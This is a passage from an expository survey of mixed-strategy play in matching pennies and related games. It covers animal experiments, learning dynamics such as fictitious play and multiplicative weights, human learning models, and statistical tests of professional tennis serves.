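Against the random opponent, every monkey favoured one side. Monkey E repeated its previous choice 98 per cent of the time and still won half its rounds. Algorithm 1 almost eliminated the side biases, but the monkeys kept copying the computer's last choice, and did so more as the weeks passed. When algorithm 2 began exploiting that habit, they largely gave it up. Since all three monkeys faced the opponents in the same order, practice could explain some of the change, but it does not easily explain why copying increased under algorithm 1 and fell under algorithm 2.

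The monkeys won slightly fewer rounds against algorithm 2, even though they had become less predictable, because the program could detect more patterns. Win rate is therefore a poor way to compare players who faced different opponents.

A side bias against a random opponent may come from ordinary learning as well as a lack of incentive. Soltani and colleagues fitted a model in which a monkey assigns a value to each side. Let *U* be the value of right minus the value of left. The monkey chooses right with probability *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*)). After each round it keeps a fraction α of both values, then adds one amount to the chosen side if it was rewarded and another if it was not. If Δ is the sum of these two amounts, then against a random opponent *U* becomes on average

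α*U* + (*P* − ½)Δ.

Near even odds, *P* − ½ is about *U*/4, so each round multiplies a small preference by roughly α + Δ/4. If this factor exceeds 1, the preference grows until it settles at a stable bias. A side the monkey chooses more often earns more rewards in total, which makes the monkey choose it still more. With the fitted values, the factor is above 1 for all three monkeys, but only narrowly for two of them, so the model explains how a bias could grow but does not firmly establish that it did.

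In *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, Harré (2018) reanalysed more than 268,000 rounds that monkeys played against algorithms 1 and 2. By the end of play against algorithm 1, the previous round supplied nearly one bit of information about one monkey's next choice, the maximum for a choice between two sides. Its play was almost completely predictable, but the algorithm could not detect the pattern. Harré also found that the monkeys used a little information from two rounds back.

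Harré disputes the usual description of the habit as "win-stay, lose-switch". To follow that rule, a monkey must combine its own last choice with the result. Copying the computer's last choice produces the same behaviour and needs only one piece of information. The two descriptions differ in what the monkeys were computing, but an opponent could exploit them in the same way under either.

### Unequal payoffs and other animals

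Other experiments gave animals unequal payoffs. In the inspection game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to pay for an inspection. The worker should shirk more often when inspections cost more, even though the worker's payoffs stay the same. Dorris and Glimcher found that humans and monkeys behaved similarly in this game. Krueger, Grafman and McCabe (2008), in *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, report that both species shirked about as often as the equilibrium predicts when inspections cost 0.5 or more, but too often when they cost 0.4 or less.

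In *Therapeutic doses of ketamine acutely attenuate the aversive effect of losses*, Oemisch and Seo (2024) had three rhesus monkeys play another unequal version against a computer. The monkeys gained or lost tokens that they could exchange for juice. They tended to repeat a choice that earned a token and to switch after earning nothing, and they were even more likely to switch after losing a token. Ketamine weakened the effect of losses for less than an hour but did not significantly change the effect of gains. An animal's predictability may therefore depend partly on how strongly it reacts to losing.

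In 2014, Martin and co-authors had chimpanzees in Kyoto play one another, rather than a computer, on touchscreens. One game was symmetric matching pennies and two had unequal payoffs. In all three, the chimpanzees' choice frequencies were very close to the equilibrium and moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. Two groups of people who played similar games, also without being told the opponent's payoffs, were further from the equilibrium frequencies. But the chimpanzees responded more to past rounds than the people did, so they matched the equilibrium frequencies better than they met the requirement that each choice be independent of past rounds.

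Tervo and co-authors, also in 2014, used a symmetric game to see what rats do when the computer becomes harder to beat. Against programs like those the monkeys faced, the rats tried to outguess the opponent from the history of the game. Against a stronger program that they could not outguess, they switched to largely ignoring earlier rewards. As Wang, Ortega and colleagues (2022) summarise the experiment's explanation in *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, the chemical messenger noradrenaline suppresses activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that otherwise lets past rewards influence the next choice.

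Wang and colleagues trained five mice to play the symmetric game against algorithm 2 by licking a left or right spout. Over 81 sessions averaging 513 rounds, the entropy of the mice's three-choice sequences averaged 2.87 bits out of a possible 3, but the mice won only 44 per cent of rounds. With a stake of one unit, they lost an average of 0.12 units per round. The monkeys had won 47 or 48 per cent against the same program.

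Even these figures may overstate how well mice play. Wang and colleagues included an animal's sessions only after it had won at least 40 per cent of rounds in three consecutive sessions, and they removed the repetitive choices that mice often made just before they stopped playing. These exclusions make sense in a study of how trained mice decide, but the results do not show how randomly an untrained mouse would play.

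The mice also differed from the monkeys in their main habit, which was to repeat recent choices whether or not they had been rewarded. In the best-fitting model, this tendency had about three times the weight of learning from rewards. The favoured side changed about 35 times a session, so the totals for left and right could stay fairly even. When other mice chose between two spouts with different chances of giving a reward and no opponent, rewards mattered more than repetition.

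In a 2025 study from the same laboratory, *Frontal noradrenergic and cholinergic transients exhibit distinct spatiotemporal dynamics during competitive decision-making*, stimulating the release of noradrenaline in the frontal cortex of mice playing matching pennies made them more likely to switch sides. Stimulating the release of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, did not. Like the rat experiment, this result links noradrenaline to more varied choices, although more switching does not always make play less predictable.

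### People against pattern-seeking programs

In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game*, Parr, Calancie and colleagues (2022) had 27 adolescent girls with borderline personality disorder and 27 without it play against a program based on algorithm 2. Each girl played 600 rounds for ten cents a round, knowing that the computer would exploit predictable choices. The girls chose between a red and a green target whose positions varied, and the program tracked both colour and side.

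Those with the disorder were marginally less likely to switch after a loss, and the more impulsive among them won more often than the other participants. A weaker response to losing could help them here, although in many tasks impulsive people do worse because they respond too little to feedback. Parr and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. It had 27 people in each group and several questionnaire scales to compare, so these links need replication.

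Switching after a loss may be especially hard to suppress. *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load* reports that people do this more when they have less attention to spare. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes an experiment by Forder and colleagues in which people's tendency to repeat a winning choice varied with the size of the prize, but their tendency to switch after a loss did not.

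Programs also differ in which patterns they look for. The computer in *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* used four types of algorithm, one of which looked for patterns in people's switches instead of their choices. Tracking switches makes it easier to detect someone who switches too often from either side than tracking left and right separately.

Even an opponent meant to be unexploitable can have a pattern. In Sundvall and Dyson's *Deliberately making miskates*, people played 540 rounds of matching pennies against several programs. The "unexploitable" one showed five heads and five tails in random order in every group of ten rounds, so a player who discovered this and always bet on the side with more showings left in the group would be right 65 per cent of the time on average.

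An experimenter who wants to measure how random people or animals *can* be therefore needs an opponent that detects many kinds of pattern and exploits them strongly. A fair coin is a better opponent for learning how they behave when their choices don't affect their expected reward. In either case, the experimenter should also test the choices with a predictor that uses more of the history than the opponent did. Against algorithm 1, monkey E chose right 51 per cent of the time and repeated its last choice in 50 per cent of rounds, so either frequency alone would have made it look nearly random. A predictor that also used the computer's last choice would have been correct 73 per cent of the time.

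## Whether players who adjust to each other reach the equilibrium

In most experiments nobody tells the players what the equilibrium is, so they can reach it only by adjusting to each other's play. Theorists have studied many rules for how players adjust. Under several of the best-known rules, each player's overall share of heads in matching pennies approaches one half, but the player remains easy to predict.

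### Fictitious play

George Brown published the oldest of these rules, fictitious play, in 1951. Each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, so the matcher plays the side the mismatcher has shown more often, and the mismatcher plays the side the matcher has shown less often. The table shows the first ten rounds if both players choose heads whenever the counts are tied.

| Round | Matcher's past heads–tails | Mismatcher's past heads–tails | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
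|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | 0–0 | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 2 | 1–0 | 1–0 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 3 | 2–0 | 1–1 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 4 | 3–0 | 1–2 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 5 | 3–1 | 1–3 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 6 | 3–2 | 1–4 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 7 | 3–3 | 1–5 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 8 | 3–4 | 2–5 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 9 | 3–5 | 3–5 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
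| 10 | 3–6 | 4–5 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |

The matcher plays heads three times and then tails seven times, and each later block is four rounds longer than the one before. The blocks lengthen because a player switches only when the opponent's total for one side overtakes the total for the other, which takes more rounds as the history grows. The players take turns winning, in runs of one round, then two, then three, and so on.

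After 5,050 rounds, the mismatcher has played heads exactly half the time and the matcher 49 per cent of the time. But the matcher has just played tails 199 times in a row. An observer who always bet that the matcher would repeat their last choice would have won 5,000 of 5,049 bets.

Under this rule for ties, a binomial test would never reject the equilibrium probabilities for either player, because the standardised difference stays at or below 1.73 however long they play, and rejection requires 1.96. A runs test would already reject independence for the matcher after the ten rounds in the table.

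Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Moon (2026) states the result more exactly in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. For any starting point and any way of breaking ties, the two players' frequencies eventually stay within any chosen distance of the set of equilibria. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so both players' frequencies approach one half.

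If a game has many equilibria, the frequencies can approach the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them. Suppose the matcher earns 1 for a match and nothing otherwise, and the mismatcher has a third action that always gives the matcher 1/4. The matcher can then play heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 in equilibrium. By Moon's theorem, if the players start without prior beliefs, the matcher's share of heads does not converge, however they break ties.

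Fictitious play also converges in two-by-two games that are not constant-sum, except in some special cases with ties in the payoffs. In the games where an outsider pays the matcher's larger prize, two players using fictitious play would therefore approach the Nash frequencies, whereas people depart from them.

### How fast the frequencies converge

Researchers measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. In matching pennies the gap is |2*p* − 1| + |2*q* − 1|, where *p* and *q* are now the players' shares of heads so far. Under fictitious play it is about √(2/*t*) after *t* rounds, or 0.02 after 5,050 rounds and 0.01 after about 20,000. If both players tossed fair coins instead, the average gap would be slightly larger, about 1.6/√*t*.

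Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) reports that Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of *t*^(−1/(*m* + *n* − 2)) when the players have *m* and *n* actions. In a two-by-two game that exponent is −1/2, so the proof establishes Karlin's conjectured rate for these games.

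Karlin was wrong about larger games. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) describes games with *n* actions in which the gap shrinks only as *t*^(−1/*n*), but this requires an adversary to choose how the players break ties. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argues that a more precise version of the conjecture is probably true, and proves the faster rate for a class of games in which the players break ties by a fixed order. That class includes matching pennies when the matcher gets one unit for a win and nothing for a loss.

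Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks as *t*^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first round. Abernethy and his co-authors showed that convergence can be slower still by constructing, for every whole number *k* ≥ 2, a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in matching pennies. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

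Some of the slowness comes from playing in separate rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that when players adjust continuously, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.

### Regret

Fictitious play is one of many rules whose averages converge, and regret helps explain why. A player's regret is how much more they would have won against the same opponent moves by playing the best single action in every round. Average regret is this amount divided by the number of rounds.

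In any constant-sum game, the two players' average regrets add up to the duality gap of their average strategies. Let *u* be the row player's average payoff, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the average regrets of the row and column players. By definition, the row player's best fixed action would have earned *u* + *r*₁. A fixed action's average payoff depends only on how often the opponent chose each action, so a best response to the column player's average strategy also earns *u* + *r*₁. Similarly, a best response to the row player's average strategy holds the row player to *u* − *r*₂. If the value of the game is *v*, the column player's exploitability is therefore *u* + *r*₁ − *v*, and the row player's is *v* − *u* + *r*₂. The duality gap is the sum of the two, *r*₁ + *r*₂.

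The ten rounds in the table illustrate this. The matcher won four and lost six, an average of −0.2, but would have broken even by always playing heads or always playing tails, since the mismatcher showed five of each. The matcher's average regret is therefore 0.2. The mismatcher averaged 0.2 but would have averaged 0.4 by always playing heads, so the mismatcher's average regret is also 0.2. The two regrets add up to 0.4, which is the exploitability of the matcher's average strategy of playing heads three times in ten. The mismatcher's average strategy has zero exploitability.

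So if both players' average regrets are small, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium. But regret compares a player's results only with those of fixed actions, so it does not measure what the player loses by missing patterns. Suppose the matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, tails while the mismatcher keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, heads. In every four rounds each player wins twice and shows two heads, so neither has any regret. Yet either player could win every round after noticing the other's cycle.

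### Current strategies that circle, spiral or settle

Many learning rules give the player a mixture to draw from in each round, and that current mixture can behave quite differently from its average over time. In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, a player continuously shifts probability towards the action that is doing better. For matching pennies the equations are

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1) and d*q*/d*t* = −2*q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1),

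where *p* and *q* are the current probabilities of heads and *t* is time. The proportional growth rate of *p*(1 − *p*) is −2(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), and that of *q*(1 − *q*) is the same number with the sign reversed. The product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) therefore never changes, which keeps the players on a closed loop around even odds. If the matcher starts at 80 per cent heads and the mismatcher at 50, the matcher will swing between 80 and 20 per cent for ever. Over each full loop, both players average exactly one half.

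Multiplicative weights is the version for separate rounds. Each player multiplies the probability of each action by *e*^(η × payoff), where η sets the size of the step, and rescales the results to add up to one. For the matcher, the new probability of heads is

*p*′ = *p* *e*^(η(2*q* − 1))/[*p* *e*^(η(2*q* − 1)) + (1 − *p*) *e*^(−η(2*q* − 1))].

Suppose η is 0.2, the matcher plays even odds and the mismatcher plays heads 60 per cent of the time. The matcher moves to 52 per cent heads to exploit the bias. The mismatcher stays at 60 per cent because heads and tails earn the same against an even matcher. The mismatcher is as biased as before and the matcher is now biased too, so the pair is further from equilibrium.

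This happens in every round. On axes that show the logarithm of each player's odds, the replicator loops curve outward. Each step follows a straight line tangent to one of these loops, so it ends outside that loop. Near even odds with η = 0.2, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 2 per cent a round and doubles every 35 rounds.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the players' current mixtures move away from any equilibrium that uses every action, and towards pure strategies. This holds even if the players use different step sizes or shrink them over time. With suitably shrinking steps, both players' average regret goes to zero, so their average mixtures still approach the equilibrium.

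A player can move towards pure strategies without settling on one side. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, studied games whose only equilibrium uses every action. Cheung showed that, with small constant steps, at least two of the players' probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and then rise back above a fixed level.

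A small change to the rule makes play spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. In optimistic multiplicative weights, a player replaces the latest payoff of each action with twice the latest payoff minus the one before. The matcher therefore uses 2(2*q*ₜ − 1) − (2*q*ₜ₋₁ − 1) in place of 2*q* − 1, where *q*ₜ is the mismatcher's latest probability of heads and *q*ₜ₋₁ the previous one. The matcher in effect predicts that the mismatcher's mixture will move again by as much as it just did. Near even odds with η = 0.2, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 2 per cent a round and halves every 33 rounds.

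Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that current play under this rule converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extends the proof to a much wider class of problems with smooth payoffs, as long as the step is small enough.

Convergence can still take a very long time. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) contrasts average play under this rule, where the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* over *T* rounds, with current play, where no single rate covers every game. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace the delay to equilibria that are close to pure. Players spend many rounds near such an equilibrium because the rule's inward correction almost vanishes when a player's mixture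 is almost pure. The number of rounds needed grows exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Matching pennies is the best possible case because its δ is one half, the largest value δ can take.

For two-by-two games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not depend on δ. The best pair of mixtures that the players use in the first *T* rounds has a duality gap that shrinks at a rate of about 1/√*T*, compared with *T*^(−1/6) in the previous guarantee. To benefit from this, players would have to know in which round they used the best pair.

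These results assume that each player learns every action's average payoff against the opponent's current mixture, but real players see only single moves. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when players of ordinary multiplicative weights respond to sampled moves, at least one of them almost always gives some action a probability close to zero.

### What people respond to

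Fictitious play requires a player to know the payoffs and see the opponent's choices, while reinforcement learning, in which players repeat choices that have worked, requires only the player's own results. Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, tested whether this difference matters by having two groups of ten pairs play repeatedly, with only one group able to see the opponent's past choices and payoffs. Among players without this information, past experience with each side affected the next choice. The informed players' choices were considerably closer to independent draws with constant odds.

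One explanation is that a player who can see the opponent's record knows the opponent can see theirs, so has reason to hide patterns. But each group had only ten pairs, so a few habitual players could account for much of the difference. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, cite a 1993 experiment by McCabe and co-authors as further evidence that informed players come close to equilibrium in two-by-two games.

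In larger games, information about past play is not enough to bring players to the equilibrium. In their 1997 study, 80 economics students in Delhi played games with four or six actions for 40 rounds, with a written record of all past play. Their choices departed substantially from the equilibrium, and doubling the prize from 5 to 10 rupees made no material difference. In nearly every case, the average payoff a player had earned from each action predicted the next choice better than fictitious play did. The students could have used the record to respond to how often their opponents chose each action, but they seem to have relied more on their own winnings.

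Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, examined every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds and a single mixed equilibrium, and added a new experiment. In their simplest model, each action has a propensity, and a player chooses it with probability equal to its share of the total. The only parameter is the starting propensity. After each round, the propensity of the chosen action rises by the payoff earned minus the lowest possible payoff. If heads and tails both start at 5, and a win pays 1 and a loss 0, then winning with heads raises the probability of heads from 50 per cent to 6/11, or about 55 per cent.

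Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper also titled *Predicting How People Play Games*, tested a different rule on the same twelve games. Under this rule, players keep an estimate of each action's payoff, always choose the action with the highest estimate, and then move that estimate a fraction of the way towards the payoff they receive. The table shows each theory's typical distance from the observed frequencies, in percentage points, calculated from the squared errors that Sarin and Vahid report. The version of fictitious play has four parameters.

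| Games | Equilibrium | Reinforcement | Fictitious play | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 18.9 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Five based on designs by Suppes and Atkinson | 26.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| The other seven | 10.6 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Erev and Roth conclude that even their one-parameter model robustly outperforms equilibrium. Its average advantage comes entirely from the five games based on Suppes and Atkinson's designs. Players in four of those games earned no money, and players in at least two of the five did not know the payoffs. In the other seven games, equilibrium, which has no parameters to fit, did slightly better than the model. In Ochs's matching pennies with equal prizes, the two did almost equally well.

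Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, drew the payoffs at random, which removed the influence of the experimenters' choice of games. They kept 40 constant-sum two-by-two games with a single mixed equilibrium. Fixed pairs played each game for 500 rounds, and each win paid four cents. They fitted the learning models to 30 of the games and tested them on the other ten. Nine pairs had played each of those ten games in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh.

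This was a much fairer test, and the equilibrium predicted play poorly. After allowing for differences between pairs, its predictions for the average frequencies were typically off by 21 percentage points in the first hundred rounds and 17 in the last hundred. A reinforcement model's predictions were off by about 3 points in the first hundred and 5 in the last. Watching two pairs play a game would give a better forecast of how a new pair would play the last hundred rounds than calculating the equilibrium. Matching the reinforcement model's accuracy would require watching about 13 pairs.

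One of the ten test games shows why learning can stall. The first player's chances of winning were:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 89% | 53% |
| First player chooses B | 82% | 92% |

In equilibrium, the first player chooses A 22 per cent of the time and the second player 85 per cent. Between the first and last hundred rounds, the first players' use of A fell from 35 to 26 per cent, close to the prediction, but the second players' rose only from 45 to 57 per cent. Against an opponent who chooses A 26 per cent of the time, the second player wins about 16 per cent of rounds when choosing A and 18 per cent when choosing B. As one player gets closer to equilibrium, the other's two choices win at more similar rates, so the other player can learn less from their own winnings about which way to move.

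All these comparisons concern how often people chose each action, not whether their next choice was predictable. Erev and Roth's reinforcement model randomises in every round, whereas Sarin and Vahid's players never randomise once they have their starting estimates. When the researchers predicted each game from parameters fitted to the other eleven, the two models were almost equally accurate. Choice frequencies therefore cannot show whether people are randomising, even when the frequencies converge to 50:50.

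## Tennis serves and penalty kicks as tests of the theory

Most experimental subjects have never played the game before and play it for only an hour or two. Walker and Wooders compare them to beginners at poker, who can learn the rules in minutes but need far longer to play well. Professional athletes have practised their games for most of their lives and compete for large prizes, and their opponents look for any habit they can exploit. If anyone plays a mixed equilibrium, these players should. Many economic models assume that people play mixed equilibria, and Azar and Bar-Eli argue in *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* that a natural game in which the equilibrium predicts play well would help justify that assumption.

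### What a tennis match reveals

Tennis suits a test of the theory because the server aims nearly every first serve towards one side or the other, observers can see which, and every point has exactly one winner. A long match also has several hundred points between the same two people. Most sports are too complicated for a clean test. In baseball, for example, the pitcher chooses among several kinds of pitch and many places to aim, and the result can be anything from a strike to a home run.

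In tennis, unlike in the laboratory, researchers can't observe the server's chance of winning for each combination of serve and guess, so they don't know the payoffs. They also can't see the receiver's guess, which may be only a slight shift of weight or attention. Without the payoffs, they can't calculate how often the server should serve left. For example, Ken Rosewall served left on 70 of 75 first serves from one side of the court in his 1974 Wimbledon semi-final against Stan Smith, and that could have been his equilibrium mixture.

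Two predictions can still be tested. The server should win the same share of points serving left as serving right, and the direction of each serve should be independent of earlier directions. Comparing win rates mainly tests the receiver's mixture, while checking for independence tests the server.

The researcher also has to decide which points are comparable. A point matters to the players only as a step towards winning the match, but Walker, Wooders and Amir proved in 2011 that in equilibrium they treat each point as if it were the only one, provided the chances of winning a point don't depend on the score or on earlier points. Players serve alternately from the right side of the court (the deuce court) and the left (the ad court), and may be stronger from one than the other. Walker and Wooders therefore divide each match into four "point games", one for each server on each side.

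### Ten championship matches

Walker and Wooders collected data on first serves from videotapes of ten important men's matches played from 1974 to 1997. They excluded the 6 per cent of first serves aimed at the centre, which left 3,026 serves in 40 point games.

Win rates differed significantly at the 5 per cent level in only one of the 40 cases, although two would be expected by chance. The exception was Pete Sampras serving to Andre Agassi from the deuce court in 1995, when he won 61 per cent of points after serving left and 85 per cent after serving right. The joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.85, so the differences were no larger than equilibrium play would produce. The same tests had decisively rejected equal win rates in O'Neill's card game.

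The servers' choices fit the theory less well on independence from one serve to the next. The runs test rejected independence in five of the point games, three with too many switches and two with too few, and the joint test gave a p-value of 0.001. Overall, even these players switched sides too often.

*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025), discussed below, objects that the gap between the two win rates was at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 point games, although hardly any of these gaps were significant. But chance would produce gaps of that size. An average point game has about 76 serves, and even if they are evenly divided, the gap has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so at least 26 of the 40 gaps should reach five points when the true win rates are equal. The real weakness is that, with only 40 point games, the joint test could easily miss moderate errors by the receivers.

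Hsu, Huang and Tang repeated the test in 2007 with ten men's matches, nine women's and eight juniors'. They also found equal win rates, but no sign that servers switched too often. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, calculates that two studies this small had roughly an even chance of reaching opposite conclusions about switching.

### Half a million serves

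Gauriot and colleagues obtained far more data from Hawk-Eye, a computerised system that tracks the ball at major tournaments. Their data cover 3,172 matches from 2005 to 2009. They discarded every service game with an error in the recorded score, which left 465,262 serves. The last column of the table shows how often their randomised test, repeated 10,000 times, rejected equal win rates for all the players together.

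| | Serves | Average share of point games rejected | Share of joint tests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first serves | 226,298 | 5.06% | 0.01% |
| Men, second serves | 86,702 | 5.02% | 2.58% |
| Women, first serves | 110,886 | 5.35% | 44.73% |
| Women, second serves | 41,376 | 4.86% | 16.01% |

The men's results are very close to the theory. With this many serves, the test would probably detect even a small error by the receivers if they all made the same one. The result for women's first serves is ambiguous, because a single run of the test was almost as likely to reject equal win rates as not. Any departure from equal rates seems small, since across all first serves from the deuce court, women won 57.9 per cent of points after serving left and 56.6 per cent after serving right, compared with 65.0 and 64.7 per cent for men.

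Gauriot and colleagues then divided the point games by the receiver's world ranking. Among women, the test decisively rejected equal win rates on first serves when the receiver was in the lower-ranked half, but did not come close to rejecting them when she was in the higher-ranked half. Among men, it rejected them in neither half. This suggests that better players are closer to equilibrium, but a rejection in one group and not in the other doesn't by itself establish that the groups differ. Rankings were available for only 69 per cent of the women's point games.

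Gauriot and colleagues conjecture that the difference between men and women comes from the greater importance of the serve in men's tennis. In their data, men's first serves averaged 160 kilometres an hour and women's 135, and the receiver failed to touch 8.7 per cent of men's first serves but only 4.4 per cent of women's. They suggest that a man who guesses badly may lose so many points that he never reaches a major tournament, whereas a woman has more chance to recover during the rally.

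### Too much switching, and sometimes too little

The dataset is large enough to establish that servers' choices depend on their earlier ones. For men's first serves, Gauriot and colleagues found significantly too many switches in 7.0 per cent of point games and too few in 2.9 per cent, where chance alone would give 2.5 per cent for each. The average correlation between one first serve and the next in the same point game was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For players who serve equally often to each side, these correlations mean that men switch about 54 per cent of the time and women about 57.5 per cent.

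The habit is weaker than even these modest rates suggest, because a random sequence of about 30 serves has an average correlation of about −0.03 between consecutive serves. Each serve to one side leaves fewer serves to that side among the rest. The habit also does the server little harm. In Walker and Wooders's example game, a receiver who knew that a server switched 54 per cent of the time could reduce the server's share of points by only about one percentage point.

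Among men, higher-ranked servers switched less, and Gauriot and colleagues estimate that the tendency almost disappears for the top-ranked player. Among women, the server's ranking made no significant difference.

Spiliopoulos examined individual men more closely, using 143,743 serves from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional matches point by point. About 69 per cent of the 391 players switched too often on average. The four players with the most data were all former number ones or number twos, and each departed significantly from independence:

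| Server | Serves | Number of runs compared with random play |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Federer | 12,413 | 10.7% fewer |
| Novak Djokovic | 8,984 | 13.4% fewer |
| Andy Murray | 4,935 | 3.4% fewer |
| Rafael Nadal | 8,708 | 6.9% more |

Three of the four therefore repeated themselves too often. Spiliopoulos estimates that players who reached number one have, on average, about 3 per cent fewer runs than expected, while players whose best ranking was 100 have nearly 7 per cent more. Players at the top of the rankings can therefore err in opposite directions and still average near zero, just as pooling hid individual biases in O'Neill's experiment.

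Servers might repeat a direction because they think receivers expect a switch. Spiliopoulos looked for signs of this but found that players didn't systematically change their habits according to the opponent's ranking. The top players could instead be exploiting a tendency that most receivers share, but testing that would require data on what receivers expect.

### When one serve affects the next

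Switching may have another explanation that is consistent with equilibrium. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, suggest that each serve has after-effects, which they call "muscle memory". A server may be more accurate when repeating a recent serve, and a receiver may be better at returning a serve like one they have just faced. If so, successive points are different games, and the equilibrium mixture can depend on the last serve.

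In the example game, the server normally wins 58 per cent of points when serving left to a receiver who leans left, and should serve left 53 per cent of the time. Suppose that this win rate falls to 54 per cent right after a left serve, because a receiver who expects a repeat returns it better. If the players consider only the current point, the server should then serve left 49 per cent of the time, which means switching slightly more often after a left serve. Both directions still win equally often, at 63.7 per cent.

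An after-effect need not change the server's mixture. If repeating a left serve raised the server's chances by three percentage points whichever way the receiver leaned, only the receiver's mixture would change, from leaning left 67 per cent of the time to 73 per cent.

Anderson and colleagues looked for after-effects of earlier serves in ten pairings among six former number ones, counting each combination of server and receiver separately. The direction of a serve depended on earlier serves in nine pairings, but the chances of landing the serve and winning the rally depended significantly on them in only two. The researchers point out that this can happen in equilibrium, because a receiver who anticipates the after-effect can cancel its influence on the results.

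The same combination would appear if servers switched out of habit and receivers didn't exploit it. Switching is therefore weaker evidence against equilibrium than it first seemed, but it is not evidence for equilibrium. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to measure whether repeated serves are more accurate or easier to return.

### Testing a whole service game

Anderson and colleagues also challenge the finding of equal win rates. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body, included second serves, and studied the whole service game, in which one player serves until either player has at least four points and a lead of two. A game has 298 possible situations, each defined by the score, whether the serve is first or second, and the directions of the last two first serves.

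For each pair, they estimated the chance that a serve in direction *d* lands in, *I*(*d*), and the server's chance of winning the rally if it does, *R*(*d*). A server who misses the first serve gets a second. If *S*(*d*) is the chance of winning the point after missing in direction *d*, the chance of winning with a first serve in that direction is

*I*(*d*)*R*(*d*) + (1 − *I*(*d*))*S*(*d*).

In an equilibrium where the server uses all three directions, this number should be the same for each direction in every situation. The server's chance of winning the whole game, which Anderson and colleagues calculated by working backwards from the end, should also be the same.

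Small advantages on each point are easier to see in the results of whole games. If every point is independent, a server who wins half the points wins half the games, and a server who wins 55 per cent of points wins 62 per cent of games. The server in the example game, who wins 65 per cent of points, would win 83 per cent of games.

The number of rejections varies greatly with the form of the test:

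| What should be equal across directions | After-effects included | Situations tested | Pairs rejected at 5%, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the point | Yes | All | 9 |
| Chance of winning the game | Yes | Six scores | 6 |
| Chance of winning the point | Yes | Six scores | 3 |
| Chance of winning the point | No | All | 2 |

Anderson and colleagues argue that previous researchers found equal win rates because ignoring earlier serves averages away real differences. That is possible, but their own tests found that earlier serves affected the results of later ones in only two pairs. The strongest rejections therefore come from a model that includes effects the data mostly do not require. They also noticed that their test statistic tended to grow rapidly with the number of conditions tested, so they introduced the test at six scores as a more cautious alternative. If that test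 works properly, six rejections out of ten is still far more than chance would produce. The challenge is therefore serious, but less decisive than the first row suggests.

### How much could the best servers gain?

Anderson and colleagues next calculated each server's best response to the estimated chances. The predicted improvements are large:

| Server and receiver | Estimated chance of winning a service game | With the best response |
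|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% |
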